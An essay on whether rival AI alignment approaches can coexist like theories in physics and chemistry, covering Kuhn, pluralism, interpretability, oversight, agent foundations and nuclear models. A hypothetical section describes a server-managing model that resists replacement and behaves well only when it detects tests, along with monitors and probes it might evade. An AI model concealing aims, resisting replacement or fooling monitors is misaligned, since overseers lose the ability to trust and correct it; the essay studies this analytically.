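# Scientific pluralism as a model for AI safety: can rival approaches to alignment coexist as theories do in physics and chemistry?

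## What is scientific pluralism, and what are the rival approaches to alignment?

Scientific pluralism is the view that several theories, models or methods for one subject can legitimately coexist, temporarily or permanently. Philosophers of science turned it into an explicit programme mostly from the 1970s on, in opposition to an older ideal in which all the sciences would eventually join into a single account of the world. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment researchers disagree about more than which tools to use. Some study the inside of trained models, some design procedures for checking models' outputs, and some doubt that either approach will get far without a mathematical theory of what a goal-directed system is. A number of researchers now want the field to let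 rival approaches coexist, roughly as physicists and chemists do with rival theories.

"Pluralistic alignment" is about whose values an AI should serve when people and cultures disagree. This is a separate question from scientific pluralism, which concerns how researchers should study a problem when they disagree about theories and methods.

### Paradigms, and the stage before them

Most of the vocabulary comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from competing ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's chemistry are examples. Students learn their field from these achievements, and in doing so absorb its theories, typical problems and standards for a good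 answer. "Paradigm" now usually refers to all of these together. Kuhn called the research that follows "normal science", in which people take the foundations of their field for granted and spend their careers solving the puzzles that the paradigm raises.

Optics before Newton was a field without shared beliefs. Some writers held that light was particles coming off bodies, some that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and some that the eye sent out something that interacted with the medium. Each school emphasized the phenomena its own theory explained best, and either made ad hoc adjustments to explain the rest or left them for later. Since writers had no shared beliefs to rely on, each had to rebuild the field from its foundations, and in their books they argued with other schools as much as they discussed nature. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists, but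 he thinks their combined efforts produced "something less than science."

The study of electricity was in the same state in the early eighteenth century, with almost as many views as there were important experimenters. Some started from attraction and friction, and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Others thought of electricity as a fluid and started from conduction, but then had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Without a theory, people also miss facts that turn out to matter. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it, because the bounce looked mechanical rather than electrical. Benjamin Franklin's theory ended most of this confusion. The best argument for it was its success with the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge that believers in the fluid had helped to invent, and from then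 on electricians shared an idea of which experiments were worth doing. The theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it won because it did better than its rivals on the problems electricians cared about.

Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it is at this earlier stage. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agency, defines the term in its short entry *Pre-paradigmatic* as lacking a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. It adds that people broadly agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm.

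AI safety researchers may not even agree on what counts as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many of them would probably accept a simple definition, that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but that research fitting this definition is often treated as marginal or as something else. Standards of evidence are unsettled too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the usual incentives in AI research reward novelty, speed and average-case improvement, and so give too little weight to rare disasters. It proposes full transparency about methods, systematic adversarial testing and very conservative inference, with the evidence presented as a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) instead of a plot of benchmark scores. The need to propose such norms suggests that the field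 doesn't yet follow them.

A "pre-paradigmatic" field can still contain paradigms. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn withdrew the idea that the early schools had no paradigms and said that every school has one. The kind of paradigm changes when a field matures. A mature paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough practitioner will succeed. On this reading, an alignment camp can have its model papers, standard tools and shared taste while the field as a whole stays immature.

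Kuhn also came to say that how much a community must agree on depends on what it does. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all used the same rules about the proportions in which elements combine, while arguing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Electricians after 1759 split over whether electricity was one fluid or two, decided that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, and carried on working. So Kuhn's account, though usually read as a theory of consensus, allows for lasting disagreement within a shared practice. It is much less clear whether alignment researchers have enough of a shared practice to disagree in this way.

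Alignment's conferences and grant programmes should probably not count as evidence that the field has a paradigm. Kuhn observed that in the natural sciences, specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum have usually arrived together with a first paradigm. He excepted medicine, technology and law, because those fields exist to meet an external need. Alignment does too. People fund its research and hold its conferences because they worry about AI, and would do so whether or not anyone had found a good theory.

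### Pluralism and relativism

Kuhn thought that rival schools within a science were rare, always in competition, and usually short-lived. Pluralists think that he and many others underrated how often rivals persist and how much good they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) contrasts pluralism with monism, the view that science ultimately aims at one complete account of the world. Pluralists hold that any model represents only some parts of the world, and that the choice of parts depends on what somebody wants to know.

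The standard analogy is with maps. A hiking map and a metro map of the same city look different because they serve different purposes, and neither is the one true map. Each can still fail at its purpose, as a metro map does if it puts a station on the wrong line.

Most pluralists distinguish themselves from relativists by keeping standards of evaluation, which they tie to a context. Relativism, as they describe it, holds that all competing accounts are equally valid, which leaves no grounds for calling any of them bad. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, sophisticated relativists also accept standards that hold within a context, so criticizing relativism as "anything goes" mostly misrepresents it. For AI safety, a working version of the distinction may be enough. Somebody who defends several approaches as a pluralist should be able to say what would count as the failure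 of each. If nothing would, calling the position pluralist makes no difference and doesn't help a developer choose which approach to rely on.

Pluralism is easier to defend when models represent different features of a thing, as maps do, than when they make conflicting assumptions about the same features, because those assumptions cannot all be literally true. Some pluralists answer that the world is too complex or disorderly for the conflict ever to go away. Others attribute the conflict to the differing interests of the people who build the models, and still others treat the models as instruments and stop asking which is true.

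The philosopher Sandra Mitchell drew a related distinction in 1992 that matters for alignment. Under "competitive" pluralism, a community keeps several lines of research open until it can identify one as right, which is sensible while nobody knows the answer. Under "compatible" pluralism, the different explanations remain permanently because the system under study has many levels and parts, and researchers can hope to fit the explanations together. It is often hard to tell which kind of pluralism applies. Social epidemiologists and molecular epidemiologists both explain why some groups of people are less healthy than others, but the existence of both explanations is not enough to show whether they compete.

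Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, urges scientists to cultivate several systems of practice in the same field, not just tolerate the rivals that already exist. He expects two kinds of benefit. The benefits of toleration are the valuable results that different practices produce when others leave them alone, even if the camps have no contact. The benefits of interaction are the further results that the practices produce by influencing one another.

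A call for pluralism in alignment is hard to assess without knowing whether the plurality is meant to be temporary or lasting. If it is temporary, researchers need some way for the competition between approaches to end, whereas lasting pluralism requires them to know what each approach is good for and how to combine the approaches in a decision about a particular AI system.

### Pursuing a theory and accepting it

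These disputes become much less heated once we distinguish accepting a theory, which means believing it or relying on it, from pursuing it, which means working on it because it may prove fruitful. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* traces this distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan in 1977.

Someone at home who can't find their keys may think they are most likely at the office, but still search the coat in the hall first because that takes ten seconds. Searching the coat doesn't commit them to any belief about where the keys are. Stepping outside and shutting the front door on the assumption that the keys are in the coat would be acceptance, which requires much better evidence.

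Scientists do the same. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren worked on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when the evidence for it was still weak. That was reasonable well before it would have been reasonable for every doctor to prescribe antibiotics. Without the distinction, it is difficult to explain how a new theory could get started, since the established one nearly always has more evidence at first.

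Laudan also offered a rule for choosing what to pursue, which von Eckardt (1990) describes in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Under this rule, it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its rate of progress is higher than any rival's, where progress means how effectively its theories solve problems over time. Von Eckardt criticised the rule with cognitive science in mind, a field whose prospects were then in dispute. The rule is also hard to apply to alignment, because comparing rates of progress requires counting solved problems, and camps that disagree about what the problems are will count differently. A more recent paper, *Rationally warranted promise*, uses an economic framework to make the choice. This is closer to the search for the keys, where the coat was worth searching because it took little effort.

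Pluralism is easier when researchers are deciding which ideas to pursue than when they are deciding which to accept. Two groups can work on incompatible ideas without either making a mistake. But a company that releases a powerful model has already relied on some of those ideas, whether or not anyone wrote down which ones.

### Interpretability, oversight and the theory of agency

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, is a convenient guide to the approaches. Its staffing figures are rough because its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. It divides the field into dozens of agendas, many of which fit loosely into three groups.

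**Interpretability** research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. The most ambitious researchers try to reverse-engineer this process. They split the network into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and then alter a component to see whether the output changes as their description predicts. Others have the more modest aim of flagging deception or recovering something that a model knows but does not say. They train probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations. All of these researchers assume that the properties that matter for safety leave traces in the network that people can find and read. They also assume that future AI will be similar enough to present AI for their methods to still work. Supporters of one rival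 agenda in the review dispute the second assumption, arguing that probes would not transfer to systems that run on something other than today's linear algebra on graphics chips. Interpretability researchers hope to predict how a model will act in untested situations, audit it before release, and perhaps alter its goals directly. Arb Research estimated that 100 to 200 people worked full-time on reverse engineering in 2025.

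**Oversight** covers methods for judging and correcting an AI's work, including work that people cannot easily check themselves. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The method assumes that it is ultimately easier to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and researchers measure where the supervision fails as the gap between them widens. Other researchers monitor the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which helps only as long as the written reasoning reflects the real one and training has not taught the model to obscure it. Oversight assumes that, with the right procedure and enough help from other machines, a judge can get a usable signal from a future system more capable than itself, without anyone having to understand how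 that system works internally. If this works, people will be able to rely on the output of models that they do not fully trust.

**The theory of agency**, or agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual work on what goal-directed systems are and how they behave. Its researchers want precise definitions of terms that everyone else in the field uses loosely, such as "agent", "goal" and "optimization". One typical problem is to find the conditions under which a system that modifies itself will keep its original goals. Another is whether anyone can design a highly capable system that lets people correct it or switch it off. The researchers assume that their definitions will fit powerful future AI, whatever it runs on and however people train it, so that theorems about agents in general will apply to it. They hope first to find impossibility results and necessary conditions, and eventually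 to produce designs for systems that remain safe when they reflect on and change themselves. Very few people do this work, and Arb Research estimated that between one and ten work on the self-modification problem.

It would be natural to guess that the camps differ mainly in how pessimistic they are. The review does not bear this out, since it gives the same tag, "worst-case", to reverse engineering, to debate and to the self-modification problem. They differ more in what they are worried about. For many agendas Arb Research lists which classic alignment problems the work addresses:

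| Problem | Reverse engineering | Debate | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent AI can fool its human supervisors | yes | yes | |
| Goals learned in training go wrong in new situations | yes | | yes |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | | yes | yes |
| Accepting correction does not come naturally to a capable agent | | | yes |

Any two of these agendas share a problem, but no problem appears under all three. This is one team's quick classification, so it is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the view that researchers in the field only partly agree about what they are trying to solve.

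### One suspicion, investigated three ways

Suppose a company has trained a model to run its servers, and the model has passed every test. An engineer suspects that during training it also picked up the aim of avoiding replacement by a newer version, and that it behaves well in tests because it can tell they are tests. This worry is plausible, and Arb Research lists published work on auditing language models for hidden objectives.

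An interpretability team would start with the model's activations. It could collect cases in which the model is known to be deceptive and cases in which it is honest, train a probe to tell them apart, and run the probe during the model's ordinary work. It could also look for the network's internal representation of being tested and suppress it. If the model then stopped behaving well, the engineer's suspicion would have strong support.

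An oversight team would not need to find the goal. It might have a second model examine each change to the servers and make the strongest case that the change protects the first model from replacement. The first model could reply, and a human judge would have the final say. The team would also read the first model's written reasoning. If this catches every harmful action, the company is safe even if nobody ever identifies the goal. The obvious danger is sabotage too subtle for either the second model or the human judge to detect.

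The theorists would ask what the engineer's suspicion means. They would want to know what distinguishes a network that has a goal from one whose habits only resemble a goal under test, which goals give a system reason to resist replacement, and whether such a goal would survive the next round of training. Their answers would be definitions and theorems, which would not help the engineer decide this week whether to switch the model off. But if a system can pursue a goal that no single part of it represents, the theorists might show the interpretability team that it is probing for the wrong thing.

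So far this looks like Mitchell's compatible kind of pluralism, and a company with enough money could do all of it. Now suppose the probe finds nothing but the second model keeps flagging the changes. The interpretability team thinks the flags are false alarms, the oversight team thinks the probe has missed something, and the theorists think neither method has been shown to detect a goal. All three can continue their research, but the company still has to decide whether to leave the model in charge of its servers.

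## Who wants AI safety to tolerate rival approaches, and who objects?

Much of the explicit argument for pluralism in alignment comes from Adam Shimi, who wrote a series of posts on the subject in 2021 and 2022, the later ones at Conjecture, a London AI safety company. He was responding to colleagues who wanted alignment to acquire a paradigm quickly. He saw two ways to do that and thought both were mistakes. Researchers could build the paradigm around a basic abstraction such as agency, hoping that a full understanding of it would make the solution obvious, but paradigms take decades or even centuries to develop, and powerful AI may arrive first. Or they could settle early on what "AI" and "well-behaved" mean, but then they might solve the wrong problem. Shimi preferred several paradigms within a loose common frame, in which anyone who proposes a solution also says what kind of AI they expect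 and what they want it to do.

Some readers told Shimi that nobody held the view he was attacking. He answered that he had heard it only in private conversations, so it's hard to know how common it was.

### Four levels of pluralism

In 2022 Shimi separated four things that can vary when people talk about pluralism, because the case for each is different.

At the individual level, one researcher or one tradition mixes methods. His example is a group of archaeologists who reconstructed a human sacrifice in the Maya city of Tikal from the burnt remains of two men. They combined bone pathology, isotopes that indicated where the men came from, missionaries' reports, oral narratives, the architecture of the ruins and religious imagery. At the approach level, different people attack the same precisely stated problem in different ways. His example here comes from Hasok Chang's history of how chemists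 explained electrolysis.

One level up, people differ over how to make the problem precise, which Shimi calls operationalization. Classical mechanics has three formulations, due to Newton, Lagrange and Hamilton, each convenient for different tasks. In alignment, one researcher may assume that future AI will be built much like today's, and another that it will work like a brain. Such choices bring in strong assumptions that people soon stop noticing. At the last level, researchers work on different problems altogether.

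Shimi explains when each level is worthwhile by imagining a problem as a space with many dimensions and "bits of evidence" scattered through it, some in clusters and others spread thin. An operationalization is a way of looking at the space that flattens most of the dimensions, which makes some of the evidence easy to see and hides the rest.

| Level | What varies | When Shimi expects it to pay |
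|---|---|---|
| Individual | One researcher's methods and analogies | The evidence is thin and scattered |
| Approach | Attacks on one precisely stated problem | The evidence lies in more than one place |
| Operationalization | Ways of making the problem precise | More than one formulation is reasonably productive |
| Problem | The problem itself | Evidence about another problem bears on the original one |

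Einstein and Boltzmann did well with a narrow set of methods because, on this view, each had found a rich vein. Historical linguists have also done very well with a single operationalization. They reconstruct lost parent languages by treating similarities between languages as signs of common descent and differences as mostly the result of sound change. Shimi expects the largest benefits at the two middle levels.

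Shimi doubts the value of variety at the last level. If a field has many problems to choose from, researchers will drift towards the easier ones. That does no harm when the aim is general knowledge, but alignment researchers have a particular problem to solve. He looked for a case in the history of science where variety at this level had clearly helped, and couldn't find one.

If Arb Research is right that no single problem is common to all three camps, then some of the field's variety comes from working on different problems, which is the kind of variety Shimi trusts least. Anyone who cites his work to defend the field as it stands would need to show that the camps are trying different approaches to the same problem.

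The idea that evidence is scattered is also hard to use in advance, because nobody can know whether the evidence in alignment is concentrated in one place or spread across several until someone has looked. Shimi recognised that he still had to make his criteria usable for alignment. He also deliberately left out money, psychology and the social structure of research to keep the model simple, but a small field can't ignore those for long.

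Shimi also warned against taking physics as the typical science. The physicist Anthony Zee describes a rule of thumb for guessing an unknown function: assume it is something dull, such as a constant or an exponential. This usually works in physics, but Shimi sees no reason to expect it to work for the functions inside a trained neural network or a social process, which are often far more complicated. Physicists owe some of their success to problems that are easy in this respect, and methods that suit those problems may fail elsewhere. The warning applies to pluralists too, because if physics is a poor guide to how a single paradigm would serve alignment, the coexistence of theories in physics is also weak evidence that pluralism would serve it.

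### Other traditions, other harms

Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued more broadly in a 2020 talk that alignment researchers draw on a narrow range of philosophy, mostly without noticing. Xuan listed five habits. The researchers expect knowledge to be stored in the weights of neural networks, not in language-like symbols. They model people as learning from experience more than reasoning, and as motivated by reward more than by commitments or principles. They equate rationality with maximizing expected value, and they judge actions by their outcomes. Xuan attributed some of this to the recent success of deep learning and some to the communities the field grew out of, mainly effective altruism and the online rationalist movement.

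Two of Xuan's reasons for breadth, political buy-in and respect for people's differing ideals, are about whose values AI should serve. The other two are more relevant to research. People who search only the philosophy they already know are likely to miss useful ideas, and when nobody is sure which moral view is right, it makes sense not to rely on just one. As one example, Xuan cites some Confucian thinkers who treat social norms as valuable in themselves, while most alignment work starts from individual preferences. Another example is that Buddhist philosophers have long discussed what happens to a person's aims when the concepts behind them dissolve, and an AI might face a version of this when it learns a better model of the world.

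Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, gave the best reply. He agreed that a project to define the good and have an AI maximize it would need many philosophical traditions. But he thought alignment could have the more modest aim of building systems that carry out a particular task as people intended, with markets, governments and public pressure deciding what the tasks are. He also argued that a field with a million researchers should spread out, but a field with five almost certainly shouldn't. Since alignment was small, he thought its researchers should follow whichever way of building AI was dominant and be ready to switch. Xuan answered that a machine needs social and moral common sense to interpret a request as its user meant it, and that this may be about as hard as defining the good.

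Shah has so far been right about deep learning, which still dominates, and language models have learned a lot of common sense without anyone first settling the philosophy. But his argument from numbers has weakened because the field has grown considerably since then. Xuan has kept pressing the philosophical point, arguing with three colleagues in a 2024 paper that an AI should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would agree on, rather than simply the preferences of individuals.

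The isolation that Xuan described seems to have lasted. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a parallel system in which young researchers train, find funding and publish without leaving the community. Part of the reason is haste. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that somebody who expects human-level AI within two years may see no point in spending time writing papers.

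A third call for pluralism comes from researchers who study AI safety from outside that community. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested the common impression that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. They searched two large databases of published research in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed about 2,800 results to 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the second largest with the difficulty of monitoring AI systems, including work on interpretability. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which included papers on agents that modify themselves or resist correction. From this they argue for an "epistemically inclusive and pluralistic conception of AI safety" that treats the field as an extension of ordinary safety engineering.

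The review shows that published safety research is broad, but it is weaker evidence about what alignment researchers do. One of its search terms was "robust", which brings in many papers on classifiers that cope with messy data. The review also left out the online forums where much of the theory of agency appears, an omission Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list among their limitations.

Their pluralism is also mainly about which risks count. *What Is AI Safety?* has the same emphasis, considering which concept of AI safety would serve people best and concluding that bias, surveillance and economic harm belong in the field along with terrorism and uncontrolled AI agents. Someone could accept this broader list and still insist that only one method works, just as someone concerned only with extinction could want many methods. In Shimi's terms, a longer list of harms is pluralism about problems, so his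 worry about drift towards the easier problems applies here.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, answers two objections close to this worry. The first is that fixes for today's systems won't scale to superintelligence. She replies that aviation safety also grew step by step, from early inspections to today's strict rules, through decades of learning from failures. The second is that talk of extinction focuses attention and funding. She accepts that focus has value, but thinks it does harm once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust in the field, and that visible benefits now could help sustain the long-term work. Her second reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but the first depends on surviving the failures. The rest of the aviation industry is still there to investigate after a crash, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone would get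 that chance after a failure there.

### Whether the disagreement will settle itself

*Disagreements about Alignment*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the competition between approaches to alignment probably won't resolve itself, although pluralists usually expect it to eventually. When two scientific theories predict different results, somebody runs the experiment, and evidence against one of them builds up over the years without anyone having to organise the process. But approaches to alignment differ most in their predictions about AI that doesn't exist yet. If developers have to get alignment right on the first try with such a system, the deciding experiment may never happen, or may happen too late to help.

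The post borrows a distinction between rowing, which is work within a research agenda, and steering, which is checking whether the agenda's foundations are sound. Engineers can mostly skip steering, because a bridge that stands up confirms its designers' assumptions. But an alignment method can work on today's models even if its assumptions about future models are wrong. The post therefore recommends that researchers state their assumptions openly, recruit outsiders to attack them, and perhaps hold conferences for that purpose.

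*Disagreements about Alignment* leaves room for researchers to work on different things, and even suggests inventing more agendas, so its objection is milder than it first sounds. It calls for agreement on whether a given agenda, if it succeeded, would have helped to align a very capable system. Two researchers could agree on that and still disagree about which agenda is more likely to succeed. Pluralists ought to be able to meet this demand, but it would rule out an arrangement in which each camp works alone and assumes that the best approach will eventually become clear.

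The dispute is about how much researchers can learn about future systems from present ones. Views range from the belief that a method that aligns today's models will align their successors, which would make alignment an ordinary science, to the belief that success today is no evidence about later systems. Most researchers are somewhere in between. One reader of the post replied that the evidence should become more relevant as AI approaches human ability, since a sudden break at that point would be surprising. The reader added that senior researchers' time is too valuable to spend on judging one another's foundations. The first argument has become stronger since 2022, because models now match or exceed people in many domains and researchers can test a good deal that was then speculative. They still can't safely test what a system would do once it was able to defeat its overseers.

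Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher who left Google DeepMind and now works at the AI company Goodfire, is close to the optimistic end. His essay "Safety as a Scientific Pursuit" contrasts an empirical style of safety research with a "rationalist" one that reasons from first principles, and argues that the field needs more empirical work. To study a predicted danger, such as a sudden jump in ability, an empiricist looks for something similar in current systems and asks which findings carry over. His list of *Research projects I'm interested in*, originally an appendix to the essay, begins with tools for searching a model's training data. He suspects the data contains surprising material that would change how people interpret many of the model's abilities.

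McGrath's preference is about the share of effort that theory should get. He thought it might deserve more if dangerous systems were close and people knew what the problems were but had no idea how to solve them. He also accepted that reasoning from first principles can open up completely new approaches.

McGrath's latest statement, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from early 2026, opposes ruling methods out by argument. Many safety researchers believe that if developers train a model against a probe, the model will learn to fool the probe. McGrath agrees that this happens with naive versions of the method. Goodfire tried a variant in which the probe reads a frozen copy of the model and supplies the training reward. The trained model hallucinated less, and the probe could still detect its hallucinations. McGrath concludes that premature judgments can close off unexplored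 solutions. That's fair, and it supports pluralism about what to pursue. But hallucination is a fairly easy test, because a model has nothing to gain from hiding a fabricated citation, whereas it might gain from hiding a secret aim.

In the same essay, McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools during training and keeping a different set for the final inspection, so that the inspection remains independent. But the essay notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. If that assumption is wrong, the tools may all miss the same thing.

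### The charge of avoiding the hard part

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, takes a harsher view of the field's variety. In a December 2024 post-mortem of the field, he compared alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that hard problems rarely give quick results, so newcomers and funders move towards problems that do, and after some years most of the field is working on those. Xuan had used the same image four years earlier to argue that researchers should look in other traditions. Wentworth instead wanted more people with the technical strength to work on the hard problems.

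Wentworth has his own plan for alignment but says in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that it isn't the only possible one. The update, the latest of his yearly statements, keeps the outline of earlier years: clear up the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to build interpretability that works reliably in new situations, then find a suitable goal among the AI's own concepts and direct the AI at it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he explained that he considers many possible plans and works on bottlenecks that recur across them. He has also tended to choose the harder target deliberately. In a comment on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), a reader recalls that he once aimed at human values because he thought them strictly harder than getting an AI to accept correction, so that solving the first would solve the second.

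When researchers choose problems this way, the theory of agency is no longer a rival to interpretability, because it is a stage on the way to it. Convergence also becomes a good sign, since an obstacle that people with different plans keep running into is probably real. This holds only to the extent that they reached it independently. Researchers who all read the same few forums might converge on a mistake just as easily.

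The obvious reply to Wentworth is that the camps disagree about which part is hard. A researcher who works on debate would say that the hard part is judging work that no human can check, and that debate is meant to solve this problem. Given such disagreement, accusing other researchers of avoiding the hard part may only mean that they are not working on the accuser's problem. The charge is stronger against someone who admits that a different problem is central but works on an easier one anyway.

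The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, goes further. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led it, reviewed other researchers' plans and argued that most of them miss what he considers the central difficulty, that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour will. MIRI spent years on the theory of agency without solving the problem, and since 2024 it has put most of its effort into policy and public argument. In a 2025 book, Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development. If they are right, it hardly matters whether the existing approaches tolerate one another, because ten methods that fail for the same reason protect no better than one. Shimi has moved in the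 same direction. In 2024 he co-wrote a long public statement with Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, and others, arguing that technical safety work is not on track and that the race to superintelligence has to stop.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that arguments of this kind can't be tested. They also complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", so a critic never knows which argument to answer. They have a stake because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to demand empirical evidence and refuse to consider any other kind of argument.

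A forecast that people could check only by dying may still be true, and it may be a good reason for caution about what to build. But it doesn't help much with choosing between approaches to alignment, because it predicts failure for nearly all of them. To affect that choice, MIRI would need to say what a less hopeless approach would achieve on today's systems.

### An attempt to produce rivals on purpose

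Shimi also tried to put his argument into practice with Refine, a three-month programme that he ran at Conjecture from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought that the field had too few conceptual approaches and that the available mentors steered newcomers towards the existing ones, and he wanted to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas". He took five people, spent two weeks with them on the history and philosophy of science and the theory of alignment research, and gave them ten weeks to write up ideas and get feedback. He did the mentoring himself, as a generalist, to avoid tying participants to any established agenda.

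His post-mortem, *What I Learned Running Refine*, gives the programme 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. The group still published about 25 posts, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

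Shimi thinks this happened because he did not optimize enough for the goal. He advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so his applicants resembled one another in many ways, and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also did not select hard enough for people who could generate their own ideas, correct their mistakes and cope with the strain of independent research. He thinks the programme should have begun with a survey of existing work and exercises in finding flaws in models of alignment. He came to doubt the goal too, because producing new researchers to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to somebody else. He decided to work on that question directly and planned no second cohort.

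A trial with five people and no comparison group is weak evidence about the success rate of such programmes. If each participant had a 20 per cent chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would still fail about a third of the time. With a 45 per cent chance each, all five would fail about one time in twenty. The result is therefore evidence only against very high success rates, which nobody should have expected, since Shimi could name just a handful of existing researchers as models. He also scored the results himself a few weeks after the programme ended, though an unusual agenda might take years to develop.

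The explanation suggests that a field can't get intellectual variety by asking for it while still recruiting from its usual places. Shimi reports that PIBBSS, a fellowship that did attract people from a wider range of disciplines, also struggled to reach the social sciences. Refine produced no radically new agendas, so it couldn't test whether they would have helped alignment.

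## How do physicists and chemists use several theories of the same thing?

Physicists describe the atomic nucleus with several models that contradict one another, and chemists have had two theories of the chemical bond since about 1930. Both cases may encourage anyone who wants rival approaches to alignment to coexist, depending on whether the theories compete or are used for different purposes. That is hard to tell without going into the physics.

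### The nucleus as a drop of liquid

A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, or nucleons. Its binding energy B is the energy it would take to pull all of them apart. Physicists find it by weighing, because a nucleus has slightly less mass than its separate parts. For a nucleus of mass M with Z protons and N neutrons,

$$B = (Z m_p + N m_n - M)c^2$$

where m_p and m_n are the masses of a single proton and neutron and c is the speed of light. The usual unit is the MeV, a million electronvolts.

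In 1928 George Gamow proposed that a nucleus resembles a drop of liquid. Nucleons attract only their near neighbours, as molecules in a liquid do, so the binding energy grows roughly with the number of nucleons and not with the number of pairs. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker turned the idea into a formula in 1935. With A for the total number of nucleons, the semi-empirical mass formula is

$$B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C \frac{Z^2}{A^{1/3}} - a_A \frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} - \delta$$

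Theory gives the form of each term, and physicists fit the coefficients to measured masses. Knöbel, Diwisch and colleagues (2015), in *Direct mass measurements of Cd isotopes show strong shell gap at N=82*, give values that in this notation are a_V = 15.747, a_S = 17.603, a_C = 0.697 and a_A = 23.747, all in MeV. The pairing term δ is zero if Z and N are both even, 12.822/√A if one is odd, and twice that if both are odd.

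Tin-132 has 50 protons and 82 neutrons, and the formula gives:

| Term | Reason for it | Tin-132 (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Every nucleon attracts its neighbours | +2,078.6 |
| Surface | Nucleons at the edge have fewer neighbours | −456.4 |
| Coulomb | Protons repel one another | −342.1 |
| Asymmetry | Unequal numbers of protons and neutrons cost energy | −184.2 |
| Pairing | Nucleons of the same kind pair up | 0 |
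| **Total** | | **1,095.9** |

The measured value is about 1,102.8 MeV, so the formula's result is 6.9 MeV too low, an error of 0.6 per cent. With another common set of coefficients, the gap is about 10 MeV. Either result is remarkably accurate for such a crude model. *Least-squares fitting applied to nuclear mass formulas* (2021) fits the same kind of formula to 2,452 nuclei by adjusting only four coefficients.

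The drop model is also the easy way to understand fission. If a uranium-236 nucleus splits into equal halves, the volume and asymmetry terms stay the same. The two halves have more surface than the original nucleus, which raises the energy by 175 MeV with the coefficients above, but their protons are further apart, which lowers it by 353 MeV. The split should therefore release about 180 MeV, not far from the roughly 200 MeV that physicists measure.

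### The nucleus as a set of shells

An error of 0.6 per cent is small, but the errors follow a pattern, so adding another small term may not fix them. With the same coefficients, the formula falls short by about 3 MeV for tin-130, 7 MeV for tin-132 and 5 MeV for tin-134, so something sets tin-132 apart from the other two.

The pattern is clearer in the energy needed to remove the last two neutrons. The formula predicts a small decline, from 8.8 MeV in tin-132 to 8.0 MeV in tin-134, but the energy actually falls from about 12.6 MeV to 5.9 MeV. No choice of coefficients can reproduce this drop, because every term except pairing is smooth, and pairing is the same for both nuclei. *Nuclear structure investigation of even-even Sn isotopes within the covariant density functional theory* (2019) reports a similar fall in tin at 50 neutrons.

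Nuclei are unusually stable when their number of protons or neutrons is 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126. Physicists call these magic numbers, and tin-132 has a magic number of both. In the shell model, each nucleon (a proton or neutron) moves almost independently in a smooth field created by all the others. Under quantum mechanics, it can occupy only certain energy levels, each with room for a fixed number of nucleons. The levels form groups, or shells, with gaps between them. A nucleus with full shells holds together especially well, and the next nucleon has to go above the gap, where it is bound more weakly.

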